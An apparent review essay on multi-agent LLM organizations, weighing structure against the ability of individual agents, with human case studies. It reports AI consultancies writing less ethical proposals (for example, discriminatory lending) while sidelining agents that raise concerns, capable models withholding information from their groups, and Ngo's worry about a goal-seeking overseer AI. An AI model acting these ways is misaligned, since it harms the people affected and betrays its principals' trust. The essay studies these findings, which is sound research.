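*PACE* (2026) gives three reasons to distrust thresholds like this. Scores can't go above 100%, which limits gains near the top and can make a smooth trend look like a threshold. Studies often compare weak and strong results from different tasks. Teams also often use more computing power than the single model they are compared with.

The trading puzzle results are fairly reliable. All three models did the same task, and GPT-5's organization cost only 16% more to run than GPT-5 alone. The 100% limit on accuracy can't explain the pattern either, because the organization raised GPT-5's odds of a right answer (right answers per wrong one) from 1.3 to 28 and left GPT-4o's at 0.3.

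*PACE* also discusses a contrary earlier finding that adding agents that talk to each other made results worse on tasks where a single model already got more than about 45% right. But GPT-5 was at 57% and still improved greatly with the expert's organization. The 45% threshold is therefore unlikely to be a general limit on what structure can add, though it may hold for the four team designs in the earlier research.

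The design matters. Jwalapuram and colleagues also tried six systems that build teams automatically, and these rarely beat a single model answering five times, although they could cost ten times as much. In one of them, agents running on GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. When the researchers replaced expert job titles with the generic role of assistant, accuracy went from 53.4% to 54.4%, so the titles do not seem to have given the agents any specialist ability.

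Easier work may require a much lower minimum level of ability, as infantry training did in the Army. *Meta-Agent* (2026) ran the same workflows with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across six tests, GPT-4o-mini averaged 82.7 and Sonnet 87.9. They scored 93.7 and 97.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 69.6 and 84.0 on MATH, which is harder.

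A fixed structure can help weaker models more than stronger ones. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared fixed structures with teams that organized themselves. GLM-5 scored 0.574 for quality in a fixed structure and 0.519 when its agents were free to organize, whereas models above a certain level of ability did better with freedom. This doesn't contradict the trading puzzles, which compared structure with one model working alone. Whether strong members gain more from structure depends on what they would otherwise be doing.

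### Wildfire teams in which bigger models did worse

In *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI*, Ji, Hyun and Chen (2026) had teams of agents fight simulated wildfires. The abler model was easy to identify in the studies above, but it was harder to identify in this one. "Embodied" means that each agent controls something with a physical position, here a firefighter, bulldozer, drone or helicopter. The 25 missions ranged from simple jobs for three agents to one in which 50 agents had to find a fire and a source of water, rescue civilians and put the fire out.

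The researchers organized each team as a tree of managers. One type of manager divides up work that agents can do at the same time, such as searching different parts of the map. The other puts work in order, so that agents find a fire before they fly firefighters to it. At every step, reports go up the tree and assignments come down.

The experiments used eight different models. Teams succeeded in 53.1% of 1,000 runs when a human expert had designed their trees. The success rate fell to 42.2% when language models designed the trees, and to 35.2% when there was no second model to criticize the design. Four earlier methods of organizing such teams succeeded in 7 to 14% of runs.

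Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, both medium-sized models, had the best overall results. They beat larger models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which do better on coding and mathematics tests. Ji and colleagues suggest that teamwork over a long mission depends on other abilities, such as staying in role, writing short reports and changing plans when new information arrives. An able member of an organization may therefore not be the one with the highest test scores. This also makes it harder to find the minimum level of ability a member needs by ranking models on those scores.

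The choice of model and organization each made a clear difference, but the researchers found no significant interaction between them. The tree of managers helped about as much whichever model they used. This doesn't fit well with the results from the trading puzzles, unless all eight models were above the minimum ability needed for this kind of work. The missions also varied so much that the test could have missed a moderate interaction.

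Stronger models can also cooperate less. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told agents to maximize their group's revenue in a setting where helping others carried no penalty. Groups running on OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups running on the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to separate incompetence from a failure to cooperate, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so.

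A very able member does not always improve a team either. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working together without fixed roles. The teams did worse than their best member did alone, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The gap reached 41.1% on machine learning tests.

### A simulated company run on six models

These tasks were short compared with the work of a firm. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulated a whole year at a software company with 15 agents in three tiers (a boss, managers and workers) and three departments. The year's goals became quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. Agents could look up earlier results, and reports on finished work went into the next plan.

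The researchers ran the same company on six models, most of which were old when the study appeared in June 2026. Another model turned each plan into a checklist and judged how many items the company had completed, on time or eventually.

| Model | Weekly items on time | Weekly items eventually | Monthly items on time | Monthly items eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 99% | 82% | 93% |
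| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 95% | 77% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 93% | 75% | 82% |
| Moonshot-v1 | 73% | 92% | 71% | 84% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 58% | 68% | no usable plans | no usable plans |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no usable plans | no usable plans | no usable plans | no usable plans |

Four of the models performed broadly similarly, and the other two did much worse. With GLM-4-Flash, the company managed weekly plans but not monthly ones. With Llama, it never produced plans structured well enough to check. Models seem to need a minimum level of ability that rises with the length of the plan, although Llama's failure may reflect difficulty following a format rather than difficulty thinking ahead.

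The numbers measure how consistently a company followed its own plans, which is easier when the plans are modest. Moonshot's monthly plans had about 24 items to check, compared with 30 for GPT-4o-mini. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was from the same model family as the winner. The company also had no real customers who could refuse to pay for a bad product.

The six companies had the same written structure but divided work differently in practice. The rules allowed managers to spread tasks widely, and the stronger models did, but GLM-4-Flash gave some roles far too much to do and hardly used others. This complicates the idea of holding structure constant. Although an experimenter can fix the written rules exactly, an organization's routines also depend on the members who carry them out.

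### Consultancies that did better work and behaved worse

A swap can also change what an organization is willing to do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, built consultancies in which managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and produced a proposal for a client. The ten cases came from real enforcement actions by American regulators. In one case, the client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal a real lender had pursued by discriminating against borrowers.

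Teams of coding agents did two further tasks. One was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, in a setting where false stories attracted more readers. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

AI graders scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, using the principles on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the organization's score minus that of a single agent running on the same model.

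| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations served the client much better than single agents did, but their work was much less ethical. Part of the difference arose because single agents sometimes refused to write a proposal, which earned them a perfect score for ethics and a low one for business. When refusals were excluded, more than three-quarters of the ethics gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the organizations' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

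The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed both gaps in two of the three tasks, mostly because the organizations' scores changed. After the upgrade, the consultancies' business score fell by about 0.58 and their ethics score rose by 0.50, while single agents changed little. The upgrade therefore made the organization less competent by the client's standard, presumably because the newer model was less willing to do what the client would have liked. Opus 4.5 differs from 4.1 in both safety training and ability, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

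Every agent in a consultancy ran on the same model, so differences in ability can't explain why the organizations behaved worse than a single agent. Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, didn't consider them. Agents that raised concerns often got no answer, and the other agents then left them off later emails. A single agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered ethics explicitly.

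This bears on the objection to Drexler. A generalist filled each role, but the narrow roles didn't use the part of its judgement that would have noticed the harm. Nobody had written "don't discriminate against borrowers" into the job of making financial projections. Defenders of the objection would expect somebody in a human firm to fill that gap without being told. Here the division of work made that less likely, and the results got worse in a way that the client's measure of success didn't capture.

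The consultancies also needed agents with a minimum level of ability. With GPT-5-mini, a single agent did much better than the organization, because the organization's agents kept getting the format of their emails wrong. The same model was an adequate worker in Liu's experiment, where a program passed the messages. The minimum ability therefore depends on the role and the structure of the organization, and a designer may be able to lower it simply by improving the mail system.

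### The weak models are generalists too

Even the weakest model in these experiments can handle a much wider range of tasks than earlier software could. GPT-5-mini fixed half of Liu's bugs by itself, in programs with uses ranging from running websites to drawing graphs.

Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-4o is therefore like replacing an able recruit with one of Project 100,000's men, in that it lowers general ability without removing it. When results collapse, as in the trading puzzles, the organization may have lacked a narrow skill rather than general intelligence. GPT-4o failed partly at arithmetic, which a pocket calculator does perfectly. An experimenter could test this by giving the calculating agent's job to an ordinary program and leaving GPT-4o in the other roles. If the score then rose to 90%, the missing ability would have been a narrow one.

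Changing the model also changes many things at once, including knowledge, arithmetic, memory for long texts, and how readily it follows a format and shares information, so none of the experiments isolates general intelligence. In the wildfire teams and Yadav's revenue game, these traits did not all improve together.

In two of them, though, a narrow program filled the important role of coordinator. One ran the phases of Liu's bug-fixing team, and the other coordinated the agents solving the trading puzzles and chose the final answer. Ngo had suspected that whatever combines the services would need a broad understanding of the world, but these programs had none. They didn't need it because every bug went through the same phases and every puzzle had the same form, so the designers could work out the coordination beforehand. Other researchers have taken this much further by dividing a puzzle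 into a million single steps, but a language model still took each step.

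## Dividing a task until weak models can do it

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, the leading language models of 2025, working alone and without tools, usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

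*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to complete all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, cheap model that lacks the special training in long reasoning that stronger models have. This is the clearest experimental evidence of how far structure can make up for weak members.

### One move per agent

Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent sees the rules, the current position, the previous move and a short procedure. If the previous agent moved a disk other than the smallest, the new agent moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. It writes down its move and the new position, and an ordinary program passes them to the next agent. No agent remembers anything or needs to know how far along the puzzle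 is. In trials, the chance of a mistake on a single move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

MAKER also asks several agents to make the same move independently. It keeps collecting answers until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. In the full run, *k* was 3.

Finally, MAKER discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again. The program can do this without checking whether the move is right. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the agent overlooked the smallest disk, which was on top of the second smallest. It found three legal moves where there should have been one, and went back and forth between them until it ran out of space. The researchers first tried to repair badly formatted answers, but an agent that gets the format wrong has often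 misread the position too.

### How voting makes a weak model reliable

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, there is only one possible wrong answer, and the votes are independent. With *k* = 3, the right answer could win through the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*). Swapping every right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*(1 − *p*)⁴. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the second.

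Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this, and the winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ, which means that it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 0.99, a system without voting would make about 10,500 mistakes over the puzzle's roughly one million moves. A lead of three votes cuts the chance of a mistake on each move to about one in 970,000. That still averages about one mistake per puzzle, so the whole task succeeds about 34% of the time. With a lead of four, the chance falls to one in 96 million, and the task succeeds about 99% of the time. Each extra vote in the lead makes mistakes 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger.

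The same formula shows what a less accurate model would need to finish the twenty-disk puzzle at least 95% of the time.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

When *p* is below 50%, voting makes the result worse. If *p* is 0.4, a lead of three votes gives the right answer only about 23% of the time, and a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. This is a clear case of an ability floor, because the same voting that makes a fairly good member almost perfect makes a fairly bad one almost useless. The floor is lower if mistakes vary, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

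Dividing the task helps members get above the floor, since one move is much easier than a million. It also makes voting affordable. Two agents can vote for the same answer only if their answers match exactly, and long answers rarely do. Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that, if *p* is 0.99, the whole task costs about 2.7 times as much when each agent is given 100 moves instead of one, and about 23,000 times as much when each is given 1,000.

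Step-by-step voting might have helped some of the weak organizations in earlier experiments. GPT-4o, for example, seemed to get each of the six steps in the share-trading puzzles right only about 78% of the time. If its mistakes were independent and each step had only one possible wrong answer, accepting an answer once it led by three votes would raise accuracy to about 98% per step and the score for whole puzzles from 23% to about 88%. Voting would help much less if GPT-4o kept making the same mistakes, and nobody seems to have tried it on these puzzles.

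### Mistakes that agents share

GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes at the Towers of Hanoi were close to independent. When the researchers ran it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, one move needed 18 votes. MAKER lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and several agents read the list from the wrong end. They treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg when it was at the bottom, and put disk 13 on it. The right answer still won, partly because these agents wrote down the resulting position differently, which split their votes.

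Anchan and Sen calculate how shared mistakes limit voting. Suppose each agent fails at a step 5.5% of the time, and 12% of the time all the agents give the same answer, right or wrong. The group will still fail at that step about 0.7% of the time (0.12 × 0.055), however many agents vote. A task with a hundred such steps would succeed only about half the time. People have this problem too. Ten copier technicians who trusted the manual's entry for E053 would have voted unanimously to replace the wrong part.

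The method failed on a puzzle only slightly different from the Towers of Hanoi because agents made the same mistakes. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried it on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a single row must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over each other. With 13 pieces of each colour, this takes just 195 moves. Every agent again had the winning strategy. One-move agents using OpenAI's o4-mini, with voting, solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

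On most moves, o4-mini was nearly always right, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It tended to leave out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Its accuracy on these moves was too low for voting to help, and adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

Pushkin and Abbé partly solved the problem by dividing the task less finely. If the first votes on a move disagree, their system asks agents to plan eight moves ahead, some from the current position and some from the one before, and tallies the plans' choices for the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 56% with 12 pieces and 76% with 13, but used nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. In a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Each agent had a complete record of the position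 in both cases, so giving a member a very small task can make it less capable even when it has all the information it needs.

Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would prevent many of the copying mistakes, since the models copied the numbered disks in the Towers of Hanoi much more reliably. If so, the minimum ability a model needs for this job depends partly on how the designer writes down the position.

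### Proofs that one agent should be enough

MAKER's success seems to conflict with two mathematical results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) consider a team whose last member answers using the others' messages. A single agent with all the information behind those messages could write the same messages itself, read them and give the same answer, so its best possible performance is at least as good as the team's.

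In symbols, let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full information and *M* the messages, which the team produces from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Summarizing a file can make it easier to read, but it can't add facts about the answer that weren't in the file.

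*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a similar result for any network of agents that pass work forward without loops. Unless new information enters along the way, the network can't outperform an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the agents see. The paper also shows that the network's loss from communication depends on how far its messages distort the probabilities that someone with the full information would assign to each answer, not on the number of agents or messages in itself.

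Tran and Kiela tested single agents and teams of agents on questions that require combining several facts, and allowed both the same number of tokens for thinking. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, while the five kinds of team averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best teams almost caught up, scoring 42.3% to the single agents' 42.6%.

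Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 200 multiple-choice questions. It got 90.7% right alone, 43.5% in a relay of three agents, and 22.5% in a relay of five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. But another three-agent relay, which used probabilities for the possible answers, scored 75.2%. These results are good evidence that bad handoffs can ruin work a single agent could do easily, but not that handoffs must ruin it.

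The proofs assume that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it has. MAKER's votes add no new information, so they wouldn't help a perfect reasoner, but they can help a model that sometimes reads a list from the wrong end. Tran and Kiela recognize this limit and tested it by damaging the text that the models had to read. When they replaced 30% of it with random words, the single agent still did better than a team that worked in sequence, but the team did better when they replaced 70%. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce the same reversal.

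*PACE* adds that the proofs' conclusion may not apply to a team when a task needs separate bodies of text or several outside tools working at the same time. Most human organizations are in this position. A saleswoman knows what a customer told her this morning, and an engineer knows which machine is making an odd noise. The proofs compare a team with someone who already knows both, and many firms have no such person.

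### When dividing pays

Fresh agents make fewer mistakes because they have less to read, but handoffs between them lose information. Anchan and Sen reconcile the proofs with MAKER by comparing these two effects.

To make the risks of successive steps add up, they measure each one as −log(1 − chance of failure). For small risks this is almost the same as the chance itself. Let *a*ₜ be the extra risk at step *t* for an agent that has done all the earlier steps, compared with a fresh agent that has only a summary. Let *h* be the risk that each handoff adds. If every step goes to a new agent, dividing a task of *L* steps pays when

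*a*₂ + *a*₃ + … + *a*_L > (*L* − 1) × *h*.

Dividing the task helps only if fresh agents avoid more risk than the handoffs add. If an agent's accuracy never declined as the amount of text grew, no term on the left would be positive and one agent would always do at least as well, which is the case the proofs describe.

Anchan and Sen illustrate the condition with an agent that checks a list of transactions. In their invented numbers, *a*₂ is 0.0005, the extra risk rises by 0.002 with each further transaction, and *h* is 0.02. From the twelfth transaction onwards, switching to a fresh agent removes more risk than the handoff adds. Earlier handoffs add more risk than they remove, so using a fresh agent for every transaction lowers the total risk only if the list has at least 22 transactions. If *h* were 0.05, the list would need at least 52. For a long list with *h* at 0.02, the best plan is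 to give each agent four or five transactions, which requires fewer handoffs.

MAKER can get through a million handoffs because each agent receives the exact position of every disk, which is all it needs. If one handoff in 100,000 had lost something essential, the system would have finished correctly only about once in 36,000 attempts. Ought's relay players, by contrast, had to reconstruct their predecessors' thinking from pages of notes.

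Anchan and Sen then tested their model on computer-generated ledgers, or lists of transactions. Each ledger began with a balance of 50,000. Some entries could be understood only by looking back at earlier ones. For example, an entry releasing a hold gave the hold's reference number but not its amount. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI. In the undivided system, a single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, any open holds and the last twelve amounts.

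The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when it had fewer than 2,000 tokens in view, and 71% when it had more than 36,000. To measure how a handoff affects accuracy, the researchers had agents continue the same ledgers from the full conversation and from a note. They used both measurements to predict how often each system would complete a ledger. A ledger counted as complete if the system updated the balance correctly for every transaction except fees and carried the balance over correctly in every note. They left out fees because a fee is a percentage of the balance, so one early mistake makes every later fee wrong.

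| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, measured | Divided, predicted | Divided, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system did better at every length, and each prediction was within 9 percentage points. It also got the final balance right more often, 64% versus 49% of the time on the shortest ledgers and 10% versus 0% on the longest.

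The predictions for the single agent are a weak test, because Anchan and Sen had measured its error rate in the same runs. The predictions for the divided system are a stronger test because they didn't use its results, although the researchers chose their method of analysis only after all the runs had finished. They also predicted that dividing the task would start to help at ten transactions, but they tested nothing shorter than 20. Their estimate of how much the handoff hurt performance was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero.

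Some of the single agent's failures also came from a limit on the length of each answer, which the divided agents rarely reached. Leaving out the affected ledgers didn't change which system did better. On the longest ledgers, the two systems wrote about the same amount of text, but the single agent read about ten times as much because it reread its growing conversation at every step.

Long texts harm some abilities more than others. In a separate trial, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. It got about as many problems wrong as before, but in a quarter of its replies it left out the answer line they had asked for. Nearly all of those replies contained the right number. An organization whose next member needs the answer in a fixed form would count them as failures, though a person reading them would probably not notice the missing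 line.

### From a puzzle to an office

The Towers of Hanoi has a known solution, so it is an odd task for testing a substitute for intelligence. A programmer can turn MAKER's procedure into a few lines of error-free code, and Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models which failed at the puzzle could write such code. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but they wanted to study whether models can carry out a plan reliably. They gave every agent the plan so that working it out wouldn't affect the results.

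MAKER therefore made a long task possible without widening the range of tasks the system could do. It did a million versions of the same job. Each agent was a language model with general abilities, but the job used few of those abilities beyond reading instructions. This partly supports Drexler's thesis about competence, since the arrangement was more reliable than any of its members. It is much weaker evidence that an arrangement can do a wider range of tasks than its members can.

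Meyerson and colleagues also fixed the size of the steps in advance, and nothing unexpected could happen between moves. The three flash organizations, by comparison, changed their plans 566 times in six weeks. An office could still use MAKER's method for the parts of its work that stay the same, such as copying figures from invoices into accounts.

Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. This is easy when agents write their moves as numbers, because the same move always gives the same numbers. But two clerks who write good letters to an angry supplier will use different words, so someone has to decide whether the letters amount to the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide. That may work well, but the count then depends on how that model compares the letters. A vote on whether to pay the supplier would be easy to count, though it would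 leave out most of what makes a letter good.

Office workers are also likely to share mistakes, because they work from the same files. If ten clerks had voted on Suchman's invoice with the first page missing, they could all have concluded that the company still owed for four items. Phoning the supplier would have helped more than asking another ten clerks. Access to information also helped when Ao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on questions about invented facts. It got 24.3% right without the facts, about what guessing would give, and 82.7% when it could look them up.

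Office work is easier than the puzzle in one way, because an office can often correct its mistakes. MAKER could not undo a wrong move, so every step had to be almost perfect. An office that pays the wrong amount can usually recover the money next month, so it can manage with less reliable members.

Meyerson and colleagues have taken a small step towards tasks that don't come already divided. In a second experiment, agents voted on how to split multiplication problems into simpler ones, solved the pieces and voted again on how to combine the results. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication has exact answers and a method that children learn at school. In less regular work, deciding how to split the task can be the hard part. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*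 (2026) describes a project to write a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check. Agents could split large statements and prove small ones, but at that time a person still had to judge where to split them.

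## Finding out who designed the structure and who repairs it

A critic of Drexler can accept every successful test of narrow parts and still say that general intelligence did the important work before the test began. Some of the best mathematicians in France arranged the work of de Prony's computers, who needed only to add and subtract. MAKER's agents completed a million moves using steps that people had given them in advance. The critic can add that somebody will have to repair the arrangement when circumstances change and it no longer works.

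This reply is easier to judge if we separate running a structure from designing and adapting it. Running it means doing the jobs as they stand. Designing it means deciding what the jobs are, who gets which information and what happens when something goes wrong. Adapting it means noticing that it no longer works well and changing it. A structure could take a lot of general intelligence to design and almost none to run.

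The substitution test covers how well members run a structure. To test how well they design one, an experimenter can give them a task that nobody has organized for them, then compare their structure with one designed by able people, using the same workers in both. The wildfire experiment came close to this. Its teams succeeded less often when language models designed the management hierarchies than when a human expert did.

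To test adaptation, an experimenter freezes the structure, changes the conditions and measures how fast the results decline. Suppose an insurance office settles claims by a written procedure, and each month new laws and products turn 2% of the claims it can still handle into exceptions. If nobody may revise the procedure or help with exceptions, the office will settle 78% of its original share of claims after a year and 48% after three years. The experimenter can compare it with a similar office that may revise its procedure to find out how much of this loss adaptation prevents. The experiment also needs a frozen office where conditions stay the same, because results can decline for other reasons, such as worn-out equipment.

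The speed of the decline matters as much as the decline itself. If the frozen office loses 2% of its competence a month, half is gone in under three years. At 2% a year, this would take about 34 years, and the office could manage for a long time without anyone who understood it. Few owners would agree to run this experiment on a real firm, so most of the evidence comes from accidents, business history and computer simulations.

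### Who combines the parts for a new task

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo imagines that developers have built many capable modules, each safely limited to its own task. For each new task, something has to choose modules and work out how to combine them. Ngo thinks this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and great skill at planning. It would probably also have to work for long periods without a fixed end, to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the modules to pursue them, so limiting each module would not make the whole system safe.

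Ngo guesses Drexler would reply that the overseer can itself consist of bounded services. Drexler does argue that optimizing a system for a bounded task is also a bounded task. He divides development into choosing the task, then designing, training, testing and deploying a system, collecting feedback and upgrading the system. His later summary, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, which can include AI research. On this view, no single part needs to be generally intelligent.

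A bounded job can still be very broad. Designing a program that translates Welsh tax forms is bounded and fairly narrow, but a job with a fixed budget and deadline could also be to design whatever program a customer asks for next, on any subject. Drexler could divide this broader job among a designer of translation programs, a designer of medical programs and so on, but something would have to decide which designer suits each new task and notice when none does. If it then creates a new designer, it is doing the broad job that the division was supposed to remove.

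This regress could end with a generalist, either a person or a learned model. It could also end with a procedure that works on any subject without understanding it, such as trying many variations and keeping the best. That procedure needs a way to score the results, and for many tasks, deciding what counts as a good result is a large part of the problem. A group of services could also improve one another in a circle, much as programmers use one version of a compiler to build the next. Programmers had to write the first compiler by other means, but they only had to do so once. To test whether such a circle could handle a kind of task new to all its services, developers can hold back a whole class of tasks.

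A regress can also be harmless in practice. A firm might change its forms every month, its method of designing forms every few years and its way of training the designers once in a generation. If only changing the training needed general intelligence, the firm could do without it most of the time. But a rival with a generalist on the staff might redesign everything in an afternoon. Ngo thought his real disagreement with Drexler was over this question of how well a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

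### A fire at a brake factory

At 4:18 a.m. on Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire broke out at an Aisin Seiki factory in Kariya, Japan. The factory was the only source of the proportioning valves used in nearly all of Toyota's vehicles. The valve is about the size of a cigarette packet and controls the pressure on the rear brakes. Aisin had been making 32,500 a day, and the companies had only two or three days' stock. By nine o'clock the fire had wrecked the production lines, including special machines that could take months to replace.

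*Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) describes the recovery, using interviews with managers at six of the companies. Sixty-two firms agreed to make valves, and about 150 others helped indirectly, such as by finding machines, drills and gauges. Most of the 62 had never made the part before, and Brother, which made sewing machines, had never made any car part.

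Aisin could teach the other firms little, because it knew how to make valves on the special machines and they had to use general-purpose ones. Its drawings also left out details that a beginner needed. Each firm therefore worked out its own method. Taiho used two drills where Toyota used one, and a workshop of six people, three of them part-time, made its own drills.

A small supplier called Koritsu Sangyo finished a prototype on the Monday and began volume production on the Tuesday. Almost all of Toyota's plants closed for two days, but some reopened on the Thursday, and by the following Monday they were all running again. A week later they had reached the output planned before the fire, while Aisin was still making less than 10% of the valves the plants needed. More than 90% of the supply therefore came from arrangements that hadn't existed 16 days earlier. This gives a rough idea of how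 badly Toyota would have done if everyone had kept to their usual jobs.

People also set aside many of the usual rules. Aisin's advertising and accounting staff helped in its plants. Toyota's employees ordered machines without proper invoices and changed workers' shifts without the required notice. Firms such as Denso and Kayaba started production before anyone had agreed who would pay for it.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet give much of the credit for the recovery to established practices, although it looks like a clear case of people using their general intelligence to repair a structure. For years, the firms had lent each other staff and studied production problems in joint groups. They had also kept so little stock that any fault soon stopped production, which gave everyone practice at fixing faults quickly. After the fire, Denso's engineers solved many of the technical problems and rewrote Aisin's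 drawings, and Aisin passed the solutions on at special meetings. Taiho delivered its valves in eight small batches a day, as it would have with any other part, and its managers explained that they knew no other way to work.

So an organization can have routines for repair, and these probably made the members' intelligence much more useful. The study can't show how much the routines helped, because it doesn't compare the firms with equally able people who had never worked together. The firms also had strong reasons to cooperate, since they were losing money every day and hoped for more business from Toyota. Their goal was unusually clear too, because they knew exactly which valves to make and Aisin inspected every one before it went into a car.

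### Able engineers who missed the change

At Kasper Instruments, an American company, able people failed to repair a structure because they didn't see that it needed repair. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) distinguish between knowing how a product's components work and knowing how they affect each other, which they call architectural knowledge. A company that has always made large ceiling fans knows all about blades and motors. If it starts to make small portable fans, it will use the same components, but the motor's weight and the blade's size will matter in new ways.

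While a product's basic design stays the same, engineers gradually stop thinking about how its components fit together. The company puts the people who work on closely linked components in regular contact. Engineers learn which information they can ignore and which solution to try first. These habits save a lot of time, but they also contain knowledge about the design that nobody examines.

Kasper made aligners, which help print circuits on silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. In the early machines, the mask touched the silicon, and either could be damaged. A newer type, the proximity aligner, held the mask slightly above the surface. Its components were nearly the same, but it worked well only if the mechanism that set the gap was extremely accurate.

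Kasper's engineers were good at their jobs. Between 1968 and 1973 they reduced the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns to five, and by 1973 the company had about half of the market for contact aligners. That year it also became the first to offer a contact aligner that could work in proximity mode. But it had only slightly modified the gap mechanism, and customers rarely used the new mode. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' processing, which had usually been the cause with the older machines. Kasper also examined Canon's much better proximity aligner and decided it was "merely a copy" of its own.

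Kasper left the industry in 1981. The same thing happened to larger firms. The table shows each firm's share of all sales from 1962 to 1986 in one generation of machines and in the next. Scanners and steppers projected an image of the mask onto the silicon from a distance.

| Firm | Share of one generation | Share of the next |
|---|---|---|
| Kasper | 17% of contact aligners | 8% of proximity aligners |
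| Canon | 67% of proximity aligners | 21% of scanners |
| Perkin-Elmer | 78% of scanners | 10% of first-generation steppers |
| GCA | 55% of first-generation steppers | 12% of second-generation steppers |

Kasper's history is the closest example here of a frozen structure in changing conditions. The company went from half of its market to nothing in about eight years. This is a rough measurement, because Kasper also struggled with automatic alignment and large-scale manufacturing and changed its top managers several times. Henderson and Clark conducted most of their interviews after everyone knew which firms had won, which may have made the mistakes look more obvious than they were. The newest steppers had also been on sale for only a short time, so their figures could have changed later.

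Still, the case shows that an organization can employ generalists and get little benefit from their generality. A fire is obvious, but Kasper's engineers missed the real problem because they relied on habits that had served the company well. At GCA, managers grouped engineers by component, so few people had the job of understanding how Nikon had changed the connections between components. Adapting a structure therefore takes someone who has the ability, gets the relevant information, and has the authority to act on it.

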